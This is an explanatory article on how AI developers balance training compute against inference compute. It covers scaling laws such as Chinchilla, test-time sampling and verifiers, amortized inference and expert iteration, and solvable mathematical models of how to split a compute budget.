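# The trade-off between training compute and inference compute in AI

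## The two places where computation can be spent

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots uses computation in two phases. Developers first train it, in one long run that can occupy tens of thousands of processors for months. People then use it, and each answer takes further computation, in a phase called inference. More computation in either phase tends to give better answers, so a developer can aim for a given quality by using more computation in training and less on each answer, or the reverse. Training happens once, while inference recurs with every query, so the best balance depends on how much the model will be used. It also depends on how well one kind of computation can substitute for the other, which researchers have studied with board games, language models, cost models of hardware and economic theory.

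### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The number of parameters, written N, is the model's size. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, appends it and repeats, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes through the model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

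Two approximations, set out by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, run through nearly all the later work. To process one token, the model uses each parameter roughly once, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. Training needs this forward pass too, but follows it with a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the correct next token more probable. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, and the sum is 6N per token. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

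training compute ≈ 6ND

inference compute ≈ 2N per token

The largest omission from these approximations is attention, the work of looking back over earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, attention adds little as long as the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). With a width of 4,096, attention takes as much compute as the 2N estimate at about 49,000 tokens, so the shortcut understates the compute needed for very long documents and very long reasoning. It works well for ordinary training runs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared 6ND with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher.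 6ND covers only the main training run, not the fine-tuning that follows. Equal FLOP also need not mean equal money, because moving data in and out of memory takes time as well.

A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, will serve as the running example.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| One token of inference | 2 × 10 billion | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
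| An answer of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 × 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |

Training this model takes as much computation as 600 million answers. The model's size drops out of that comparison: 6ND divided by 2N is 3D, so training always matches the cost of processing three times the training data at inference, here 600 billion tokens. (The tokens of a user's question cost 2N each as well; the example ignores them.)

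### The Chinchilla rule

A training budget fixes only the product of N and D, so instead of using 200 billion tokens, a developer could train a larger model on 50 billion or a smaller one on a trillion. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of any increase in the budget should go into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in 2022.

The team judged models by their loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. The team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best model size for each compute budget in three ways. All three methods suggested growing N and D in about equal proportion. Doubling both takes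 four times the compute. The team then tested the prediction at full scale. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0%. Running Chinchilla also took a quarter of the compute per token, 2N, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

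The third of the three methods was to fit a formula to the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments, and the original paper's estimates were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the printed constants fitted them poorly. Those constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the original paper's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding increased the error. The corrected fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366,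 and gives a best ratio of around 20.

With those constants, the example model has a predicted loss of about 2.13, of which 1.82 is irreducible, 0.16 comes from limited size and 0.15 from limited data. The size and data terms should be nearly equal. At the lowest loss for a given budget, making the model slightly larger and training it on proportionally less text lowers the size term by exactly as much as it raises the data term, which happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. A model that meets this condition is Chinchilla-optimal. The example model meets it almost exactly, and the table of optimal sizes in the 2022 paper has a nearly identical entry, with 10 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens.

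In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but when they refitted the formula under each reading, they got about 20 tokens per parameter every time. This supports the ratio for the 2022 data but is weaker evidence for other data or far larger budgets. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on two grids of 404 and 134 training runs. They found that it does well in the middle but errs by several percent where N and D are badly out of proportion. They attribute this to an interaction between size and data, which the formula leaves out because it simply adds a penalty for each. Raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At the largest budgets, the two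 formulas disagree about the best ratio by a factor of a hundred, and the newer one follows the measured trend more closely. Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore best read as a rule of thumb for conventional training at moderate scale.

The rule gives the lowest loss for a given *training* budget, which does not include the compute used to run the model afterwards.

### Ways of shifting the balance

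Several techniques improve answers by using more compute at inference. In longer reasoning, often called chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and each token it writes adds to the compute used. Repeated sampling draws several answers to the same question, which differ because the model picks tokens partly at random, and keeps one. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) classes longer reasoning as a sequential method and repeated sampling as a parallel one, and many systems combine the two. A system can choose among samples with a verifier, which is a program or a second model that scores answers. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes verifiers that give a finished solution a single score from those that grade each step of the reasoning.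 Tree search explores many possible continuations before choosing a step, or a move in a game, and drops weak branches along the way.

The usual measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 10%, at least one of ten samples is correct 65% of the time. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that pass@k for a whole test has to be computed for each question and then averaged, because computing it from the average p gives too high a figure. Suppose a test has two questions, one that the model gets right 20% of the time and one that it never gets right. The average p is again 10%, but pass@10 is only 45%, because more attempts don't help with the second question. Pass@k also counts a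 question as solved if any of the k samples is correct, even if nobody has identified which one, so it is an upper bound on what a verifier could achieve. Drawing k samples takes k times as much compute as drawing one.

Other techniques instead use extra training to reduce the compute needed for each later answer. Overtraining, now common practice, means training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger and more capable one. Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least to a trained model.

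### The equal-performance curve and the exchange rate

Such techniques can be compared on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per query on the vertical axis. Each point represents a way of building and running a system, and an equal-performance curve connects all the points with the same score on a chosen test. The curve slopes downward because a system with less training needs more inference to reach the same score. The exchange rate is the factor by which inference compute must increase to make up for a given cut in training compute, or the reverse. Both the curve and the exchange rate depend on the test, so the curve for arithmetic may look very different from the curve for translation.

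These charts almost always have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal factors: each step from 1 to 10 to 100 has the same length. Suppose that every tenfold cut in training calls for r times more inference, wherever one starts. Moving one step to the left then always raises the curve by log₁₀ r steps, and the curve is a straight line. In symbols, with T for training compute and I for inference compute,

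I = constant × T^(−s), so log I = constant − s · log T

The slope is −s, where s is the exchange rate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ten times less training takes ten times more inference if s is 1, and a hundred times more if s is 2. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured such lines for programs that play the board game Hex and found them straight. Ten times more training replaced about fifteen times as much computation during play, which gives a slope of about −log₁₀ 15, or −1.18. The same rate can be quoted as a factor of fifteen for a factor of ten or as 1.18 orders of magnitude for one, and the two are easy to confuse.

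Where the curve bends, the rate of exchange between training and inference compute changes, and the slope at a point is the rate for small changes around it. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a 2024 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses the rate in this local sense, which economists call an elasticity. In a companion analysis, Epoch AI estimates that adding one order of magnitude of either kind of compute saves about one order of magnitude of the other, though with substantial uncertainty, and expects this to work over only a few orders of magnitude.

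The loss formula shows that shrinking a model while holding its loss fixed takes more and more training compute, and eventually becomes impossible. With the corrected constants, a model half the size of the example, at 5 billion parameters, can reach the same loss of 2.13 on 500 billion tokens. This halves the compute per token at inference and takes only a quarter more training compute. Halving the model again, to 2.5 billion parameters, takes about 3.5 trillion tokens and multiplies training compute by another 3.5. At 1.25 billion parameters, the loss due to size alone exceeds the target, so no amount of text is enough. The exact figures deserve little trust, because the later steps involve very many tokens per parameter, where Videau and colleagues found the formula weakest. But the same pattern follows from any formula in which a small model has some extra loss that more data cannot remove.

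### One query and a lifetime of queries

"Inference compute" can mean the computation behind one answer or the sum over every answer a model ever gives. The equal-performance curve uses the first meaning, since the quality of an answer depends on the work that went into that answer. A developer's bill depends on the second. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, write the whole bill as

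total compute ≈ 6ND + 2N × lifetime tokens

where lifetime tokens are all those the model will process for users, questions and answers together, before it is retired. Popular models can handle billions of tokens a day. At two billion a day, the example model would use as much compute in 300 days of service as its training took.

If the exchange rate is ten for ten, a system with a tenth of the example model's training compute gives equally good answers when it uses ten times as much compute on each one.

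| Answers over the model's life | Example model, total FLOP | A tenth of the training, ten times the inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 60 million | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 600 million | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²³ |

The lightly trained system needs less than an eighth as much total compute as the heavily trained one to answer a million difficult questions, but five times as much to serve a mass-market product. The two systems use the same amount at 60 million answers. That number depends on how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for less training. At Jones's rate, where a tenfold cut in training compute requires fifteen times as much inference compute, it would fall to about 39 million.

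Ten times the inference compute yields about 32 times as many tokens, because the lightly trained model is also smaller. Under the Chinchilla rule, a tenth of the training compute produces a model about 3.2 times smaller, with 3.2 billion parameters trained on 63 billion tokens, and each token it generates takes about 3.2 times less compute. It can therefore write some 32,000 tokens per question, enough for 32 separate attempts of 1,000 tokens each. Experiments would have to show whether 32 attempts by the smaller model equal one by the larger. The lifetime total is a forecast because, as Sardana and colleagues point out, developers must settle N and D before they know how much use the model will get.

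## Theory: learning as computation done in advance

Training and inference can replace each other because much of the work of answering a question can be done before or after someone asks it. Before electronic calculators, an engineer who needed a logarithm could work it out by hand or look it up in a printed table. The tables took years to compile, but a lookup took seconds, and the work of compiling was spread across thousands of users. Training a model is like compiling a table, except that a trained model also produces answers to questions that did not appear in training, as long as they resemble ones that did.

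Amortized computation is work done in advance and stored for reuse. The name comes from the accounting term for spreading a cost over time. Online computation is work done for a single query when it arrives. If preparation takes C units of compute and reduces the compute per query from a to b, with equally good answers, it saves compute overall after C/(a − b) queries. Most of the theory is about whether the answers are equally good, because stored answers are often somewhat worse than fresh ones.

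### One learned function for many queries

The idea developed in research on probabilistic inference, which works out the likely causes of observations. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) described algorithms that compute upfront so that they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) then argued that human brains do something similar. They pointed out that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones.

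They tested whether people reuse earlier computation by giving them a puzzle about military officers whom an enemy is trying to bribe. An officer defects with probability 70% if his superior defects and 30% if the superior stays loyal. One question was whether a mid-ranking officer had defected, given what two subordinates did. A harder question was about the general at the top, and people could answer it by building on their answer to the easier one. Among the 73 participants who saw the easier question first, each person's answer to it correlated modestly (0.28) with their answer to the harder one. There was no significant correlation among the other 73, who saw the harder question first. In a second experiment, when the easier question came first, people answered the harder one faster relative to a similar question with nothing to reuse.

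*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the general form. Each query x poses a problem with an objective f(y; x) defined for every possible solution y, and the best solution y*(x) minimizes f. An online solver starts from scratch and improves y step by step. A fully amortized model is a learned function ŷ(x) that outputs a solution directly, without evaluating f. A semi-amortized model combines the two, typically by starting from a learned solution and improving it in steps that use f. In these terms, a language model that answers immediately is close to fully amortized. One that draws many samples and picks the best with a verifier is semi-amortized, with the verifier's score used in place of f.

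Amortization can make solving each problem much faster. In one of Amos's examples, on images of handwritten digits, a network solves a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while an iterative solver takes 8 seconds to reach the same quality. If training that network took an hour, it would make up that time after about 450 batches. But Amos notes that amortization works best on a narrow family of problems in which similar queries have similar solutions. It seldom helps with problems that are intractable even one at a time, and it typically can't match the accuracy of a standard solver. Training also often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have.

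### The amortization gap

The loss of quality from using one learned function, instead of solving each problem separately, is the amortization gap:

gap(x) = f(ŷ(x); x) − f(y*(x); x)

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the amortization gap in variational autoencoders, image models that describe each picture by a short list of hidden variables. A network called the encoder estimates in a single pass which hidden values probably lie behind a picture. The estimate falls short of the ideal for two reasons. It has to take a simple mathematical form, such as a bell curve, and the encoder may not find the best bell curve for that picture. The second shortfall is the amortization gap. To separate the two, the researchers ran a slow optimization for each picture and compared the result with the encoder's output.

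| Images | Total shortfall (nats) | Amortization gap | Gap with a larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.77 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Simplified photographs (CIFAR) | 52.22 | 37.47 | not tested |

(A nat is the unit of log-probability when using natural logarithms.) The gap made up about half of the shortfall on digits and nearly three quarters on photographs, the hardest of the three to model. It arose because a single function could not fit all the pictures perfectly, not because they were unfamiliar, since they came from the training set.

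A larger encoder narrows the gap but requires more training compute. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes an alternative that requires more inference compute instead, which is to use the network's output as a first guess and refine it for each data point. Enlarging the encoder can also backfire. According to *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), an encoder with too much capacity fits the training set closely and generalizes worse to new data.

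Amortization handles rare queries poorly because training minimizes the average error. If one kind of query makes up a millionth of the training data, eliminating its error improves the average by only a millionth of that error, so the model's limited capacity goes to more common queries. The computation spent preparing for a rare query is also reused only a few times, which is why Gershman and Goodman recommend storing frequent inferences in preference to rare ones. People similarly depend on what they have practised. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) changed the mix of questions participants saw, and this controlled whether participants gave too little weight to new evidence or too little to what they knew beforehand.

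An online solver doesn't depend on past queries in this way. Amos therefore suggests passing a query to a slower solver where a quick check can show that the model's solution is poor. Most queries still get the model's faster answer.

### When to plan and when to rely on habit

Animals face the same choice. In a standard experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. Experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rats eat their fill of it, and count lever presses without delivering any food. Rats that had moderate training press much less, while those that had extensive training keep pressing out of habit.

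*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this with a model of two controllers. One stores a single number for each action, its expected long-run reward. The number doesn't record which food the reward was, so it stays the same when the food loses its appeal. The other controller searches the tree of possible consequences at the moment of choice. It reflects the change at once, but the search takes more computation and adds some error with each step of lookahead. In the model, the animal acts on whichever estimate is less uncertain.

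Simulated animals switched to habit with long training, as the rats did. The model also accounts for two exceptions. Rats that can take two actions for two different foods stay flexible even after long training, because their experience is divided between the actions. Going to the tray also stays flexible, though the evidence for this is weaker, because that action is only one step from the reward and the search is short. The model is deliberately simplified and reproduces the direction of these effects better than their size. It also accounts for stored answers becoming outdated, which the average error leaves out. Practice on a stable task and a long search both favour storing the answer, while change and variety favour working it out again.

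The same trade-off appears in planning under uncertainty, where a robot, for example, can't observe its situation directly and has to act on probabilities. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) compares two ways of planning for such tasks, whose standard mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Offline planning computes in advance what to do in every possible situation. An exact offline plan consists of many pieces, and with two actions and two possible observations, their number can grow from 2 to 8, 128 and 32,768 as the plan extends from one step to four. Even approximate methods often took more than an hour on large problems, and a small change in the environment could mean recomputing everything. Online planning looks ahead only from the current situation, but it has to finish before the next action is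 due.

In their survey, Ross and colleagues favour computing a rough plan offline, then using it to guide a short online search. The plan provides estimates of what lies beyond the search's horizon, so the search need not go as deep. They report that the best online methods matched the quality of leading offline ones with a fraction of the computation, and that combining the two can greatly reduce total offline and online time.

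### Expert iteration: turning search into weights

In the mixed systems so far, preparation helps the online work. It can also go the other way, with the results of online work becoming training data. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, did this for Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. Their method, expert iteration, pairs a neural network (the "apprentice"), which picks a move in one pass, with a tree search (the "expert"), which simulates 10,000 games before each move. It repeats four steps:

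1. The network plays against itself, which produces a set of board positions.
2. The search analyses each position and records what share of its simulations went to each move.
3. The network trains to predict those shares from the position alone.
4. The search takes in the improved network, which steers it towards promising moves, and the cycle starts again.

Recording each move's share of the simulations keeps more information than recording only the chosen move. If 5,500 simulations went to one move and 4,000 to another, the network learns that the two are nearly equal. Networks trained either way predicted the search's choice about equally often, but the one trained on shares was stronger by 50 Elo points, enough to win about 57% of games against the other.

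In the fourth step, each possible move a in a position s gets a bonus on top of its usual search score:

bonus = w × π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the network gives to the move, n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and w is a weight, which the team set to 100. The bonus shrinks with every trial, so the network's probabilities guide the search at first, but the simulation results can outweigh them later.

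Before starting the full cycle, the team trained a network on 400,000 moves chosen by a plain search. Without searching, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so one pass through it was about as good as 10,000 simulations. The training data had taken some 4 billion simulations, which the network would save after 400,000 moves of play, leaving aside the compute needed to train and run it. This turns inference compute into training compute, because simulations that could have chosen 400,000 moves once now help to choose any number of later ones.

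Putting the network back into the search helped much more than extra simulations did. The guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games, although consulting the network made it about half as fast. Spending the extra time on twice as many simulations won only 56%. After further cycles, later networks comfortably beat the *searches* from earlier in training, so the method is not limited to the strength of its first teacher. The final system won 59% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, even when MoHex ran ten times as many simulations. (A stronger version of MoHex existed, but the team could not obtain it.)

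Anthony and colleagues say the speed of learning depends on how much better the search is than the network that guides it, and on how closely the next network can match the search. Any shortfall in that match is an amortization gap. The cycle stalls if the search doesn't improve on the network or if the next network can't learn what the search finds. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, applied the same cycle to Go with about 100,000 times as much training computation.

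### How much to plan while learning

A developer who trains this way must choose how long each search runs. Longer searches give better training examples, but fewer of them. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) fixed the total time for an AlphaGo Zero-style method and varied the number of simulated paths, or traces, per step. The best setting was 8 traces for balancing a pole on a cart (500 seconds in total), and 32 for both getting an underpowered car up a hill (150 minutes) and driving a car to a target (270 minutes).

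The driving task shows the problems with both too much and too little search. With 128 traces per step, the system completed only 93 attempts and was still learning when time ran out. With 16 traces, it completed 750 attempts but settled early on a worse way of driving, probably because such short searches gave unreliable examples. It did best with 32 traces, completing 332 attempts. These are small tasks with three runs per setting, so the numbers won't carry over to other systems. The experiment also divides only the training budget. It shows that search can be worth the compute during training, but not how much search to do once the system has users.

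### How many stored solutions replace one online step

In *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026) derived an exchange rate mathematically for a simple kind of semi-amortized system. The system solves M problems in advance and stores the solutions. When a new problem arrives, it retrieves the solution to the most similar of these problems and improves it with K steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill on the cost function. The researchers ask how large M must be to guarantee an error of at most ε on every problem.

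In the easier of two cases, the cost function is a well-rounded bowl, and each step shrinks the remaining error by at least a constant factor ρ, which is less than 1. Leaving out constants, it is then enough to store

M ≈ (ρ^K / ε)^d

solutions, where d is the number of ways in which the problems can vary. Pan and colleagues also proved that no system of this type can do much better: the minimum has the same form, with √ε in place of ε.

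In their test problems, ρ was about 0.77 and d was 6. By the formula, saving one online step requires nearly five times as many stored solutions, and saving ten requires several million times as many. If the problems varied in 12 ways instead of 6, saving one step would require 23 times as many. The formula thus expresses mathematically Amos's advice to amortize only a narrow family of problems. Stored solutions add nothing beyond about log(1/ε)/log(1/ρ) steps, because gradient descent alone can then reach an error of ε. In the example, this is about 18 steps for an error of 0.01.

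The exchange rate therefore isn't constant. On logarithmic axes, this formula gives a curve that gets steeper as K grows and ends at the threshold, whereas Jones found straight lines for Hex.

In the harder case, the cost function is very flat near its lowest point, so gradient descent becomes very slow. The storage needed for a given speed-up then grows much more slowly, as a power of K rather than exponentially as in the first case. Tests on regression problems were consistent with this: more storage substantially reduced the number of steps in the flat cases but barely reduced it in the well-rounded case. Pan and colleagues conclude that "amortization helps most where online computation is expensive."

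The theory covers a lookup table of exact solutions to convex problems, in which any local minimum is also a global one. A neural network generalizes in ways a lookup table can't, and the number of stored solutions is not the same as training FLOP. The formulas can't predict the rate at which training compute can replace inference compute in language models, but they suggest that it may depend on how fast the computation done after a query arrives converges and how varied the queries are.

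### Computing between training and the question

A model can also do computation in advance after training ends. Language models often receive a context, such as a set of documents or a code repository, well before anyone asks about it. In *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025), the model uses this time to reason about the context and write down inferences that may be useful later. When a question arrives, it reads these notes along with the context. The model's parameters don't change, so the results of the earlier computation are stored as text.

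The team split mathematics problems into a context and a question. With notes on the context prepared in advance, models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the compute at question time. When ten questions shared one context, the average weighted compute per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. The weighting counts a token generated while the user waits as ten times one generated beforehand, so the figure reflects the value of a quick response as well as the saving in computation. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the context, which fits the theory, because computation spent on notes is wasted if nobody asks the questions they address.

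Robot planning is another intermediate case. Some robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. The usual planner tries out thousands of action sequences in the world model each time it replans, then discards the work. In *LeFlow*, Huang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second network on recorded episodes to propose whole paths from the current scene to the goal. On four simulated tasks, their planner was 4.5 to 14.4 times faster than the usual search and succeeded more often, in 87% to 100% of attempts compared with 68% to 89%. The extra success probably comes from the recordings, which contain information about good paths that a search from scratch has to rediscover.

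LeFlow still does some computation at inference time. It generates 64 candidate paths, simulates each in the world model and carries out the best. Without this step, success on a jointed-arm reaching task fell from 87.5% to 77%. The planner did equally well on episodes held out of its training, but these came from the same four environments, and amortization should do well on new cases similar to those in training.

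### The analogy with fast and slow thinking

Several of these works borrow from dual-process psychology, which Daniel Kahneman popularized. It distinguishes System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow, deliberate and explicit. Anthony and colleagues compare their network to System 1 and their tree search to System 2, and *Learning to Play* (2026) makes the same comparison for learning and planning in general.

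The comparison between animals and machines holds for both drawbacks and benefits. Rats and people store the results of earlier work, which makes them less flexible, and frequent use favours storage in animals as it does in machines. Expert iteration also resembles human practice, where study sharpens intuition and better intuition makes further study more productive. Moerland and colleagues suggest that this mutual benefit may be one reason humans have both intuition and deliberate thinking, but experiments on tasks with poles and cars can't test that explanation.

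The comparison with human fast and slow thinking is much weaker as a description of mechanism. *Learning to Play* notes that nobody knows how similar artificial and human thought processes are. Psychologists describe System 2 as conscious and rule-based, whereas the tree search in Hex tallies wins over thousands of simulated games. In the rat studies, damage to different brain areas disrupts habit and planning separately. A language model has no such division, because the same network with the same parameters produces every token of both a long chain of thought and an instant answer. Its slow thinking consists of many fast steps, each of which depends on what the model learned in training.

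## Theory: mathematical models that can be solved exactly

Amortization explains why training and inference can replace each other, but not how to divide a budget between them. To calculate the best division, researchers have built models simple enough to solve entirely or almost entirely with algebra. Two of them replace the language model with linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to noisy data. Another represents reasoning as a random walk.

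### Repeated attempts at questions of unequal difficulty

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, starts from the fact that some questions are harder than others. Each question in the model has a numerical answer that varies from draw to draw, much as people disagree about what a blurred photograph shows. The draws follow a bell curve around a true mean, with variance σ²/τ. The precision τ differs between questions, and a low τ makes a question hard. For small t, the share of questions with a precision below t is proportional to t^(h/2), so a smaller h means more very hard questions. (Levi writes β for h, which here would clash with the β of the Chinchilla formula.)

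Training fits a linear function of d fixed features to n questions, each with one noisy answer. This resembles fine-tuning only the last layer of a network. At test time, the system makes k independent attempts at each question, and a perfect verifier counts the question as solved if any attempt is within a small tolerance of the correct answer.

Suppose first that training has found the true means. On a hard question, the chance s that one attempt succeeds is proportional to √τ, because a wider bell curve has less of its area inside the tolerance. The share of questions with a success chance below s is then proportional to s^h. After k attempts, the unsolved questions are mostly those with a chance below about 1/k, so

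failure after k attempts ≈ constant × k^(−h)

With h = 3, doubling the attempts cuts failures by a factor of eight.

With limited training, the prediction misses the true mean, which makes even questions of ordinary precision hard. These questions add a second term to the failure rate, proportional to k^(−g), where g is inversely proportional to the prediction's mean squared error. Once n is well above d, that error falls as d/n, so g grows in proportion to n. The term with the smaller exponent dominates when k is large. The observed exponent therefore rises with training data until it reaches h, then stops rising because more data doesn't make the answers less variable.

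This derivation applies to questions of moderate precision. If the answer hardly varies between attempts and the prediction lies outside the tolerance, further attempts almost never succeed. The law is therefore better read as describing a range of k than the limit as k goes to infinity.

The allocation rule comes from minimizing R × (a/n) + b·k^(−h(n)) on a fixed budget. Here a/n is the prediction error, R is the weight given to it, and h(n) is the exponent after training on n examples. A training example costs c_n and an attempt costs c_k. (For a system in service, c_k has to cover one more attempt at every query it will ever receive.) At the best split, the last unit of compute reduces the total equally in either use:

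[R·a/n² + b·k^(−h(n))·h′(n)·ln k] / c_n = b·h(n)·k^(−h(n)−1) / c_k

The new term contains h′(n), the rise in the exponent per extra example. It represents a second benefit of training, because more training makes every later attempt more useful. The term is zero once the exponent stops rising.

For example, suppose R, a and b are all 1, an attempt uses as much compute as ten training examples, and the compute budget is enough for 1,000 training examples. The exponent is n/200, up to a maximum of 3.

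| Training examples | Attempts | Exponent | Failures per million | Failures plus prediction error, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 1 | 12,500 | 17,500 |
| 400 | 60 | 2 | 278 | 2,778 |
| 600 | 40 | 3 | 16 | 1,682 |
| 800 | 20 | 3 | 125 | 1,375 |

If only failures count, the best choice is 600 examples, where the exponent stops rising, and any further budget should go to attempts. This matches Levi's advice to train until the exponent is near its limit and then favour attempts. If prediction error also counts, the best split is about 790 examples and 21 attempts. In this case, doubling the budget lowers the share spent on attempts from 21% to 15%, because failures fall as 1/k³ while the error falls only as 1/n. The advice therefore depends on R, which the developer has to choose.

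Levi tested the rising exponent on photographs labelled by many people (CIFAR-10H) and on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The mathematics test used a small language model trained on 10 to 6,309 solutions from a larger one. In both tests, the failure curve steepened with more training data and then stopped steepening. The photograph test is weaker evidence because it treats the class numbers 0 to 9 as a scale and draws the attempts from a bell curve, as the theory does. A more demanding test would take checkpoints from one large training run, draw thousands of answers per question from each, and check whether the slope rises and then stops rising.

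Several of the assumptions don't hold for real models. Their features change during training, and few tasks have a perfect verifier. Levi acknowledges that a stronger model may also make the task easier, which would move the plateau. In the theory, each attempt draws a new answer and compares it with one fixed prediction, whereas a language model draws new predictions for one fixed answer. Levi argues that the exponent is the same either way. That seems to require the model's own answers to vary more on harder questions, since otherwise τ would not affect its chance of being correct.

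### Choosing among candidates with an imperfect judge

Developers often have no perfect verifier and ask another language model to pick the best answer. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a solvable model of this setup. The true answer to a question is a weighted sum of d features, and training provides n examples with noise of standard deviation σ. The system learns the weights by Bayesian linear regression, starting with a bell-curve prior of width γ around zero for each weight and updating it with the data. Its prediction for a new question is a bell curve with mean m and spread s, from which it draws k candidate answers.

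The judge has its own estimate of the answer and scores each candidate by minus the squared distance from that estimate. The system then picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. At zero temperature it always picks the top-scoring candidate, and at high temperature it picks almost at random. The error is the mean squared distance between the chosen candidate and the true answer.

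With a perfect judge, zero temperature and many candidates,

error ≈ (π s² / k²) × exp(Δ²/s²)

where Δ is the gap between m and the truth. Near the truth, the distance to the closest candidate shrinks as 1/k, so the squared error shrinks as 1/k². More training leaves this exponent at 2, whereas it raised the exponent in Levi's model. The reason is that every question here has the same noise, so there is no tail of very hard ones.

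Extra data have little left to improve once n is far above d. The spread s is then close to σ, which no amount of data reduces, and training helps only by shrinking Δ. Let q be the average of Δ² divided by σ². For features with variance 1 and a mean squared true weight of v,

q ≈ v·d²σ² / (n²γ⁴)

Increasing the number of candidates by 1% lowers the error by about 2%, while increasing the amount of data by 1% lowers it by about 2q/(1 − 2q)%. Adding candidates is therefore the better choice when q is below 1/3.

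With settings from Halder and Pehlevan's simulations (d = 10, σ = 0.0001, γ = 0.001 and v = 4) and 10,000 training examples, q is 0.04. Adding 10% more candidates then cuts the error by 17%, while adding 10% more data cuts it by 0.7%. By the same formula, adding data becomes the better choice below about 3,500 examples.

Extra data becomes more valuable relative to extra candidates when the problem is harder, which here means that the training answers are noisier. Doubling the noise, σ, raises the benefit of ten per cent more data from 0.7% to 3.8%, and tripling it raises the benefit to 16.8%, almost as much as the 17.4% from extra candidates. With noisier examples, the system relies more on its prior, which pulls the centre of its candidates away from the truth. In experiments with language models, the value of extra sampling also depends on difficulty.

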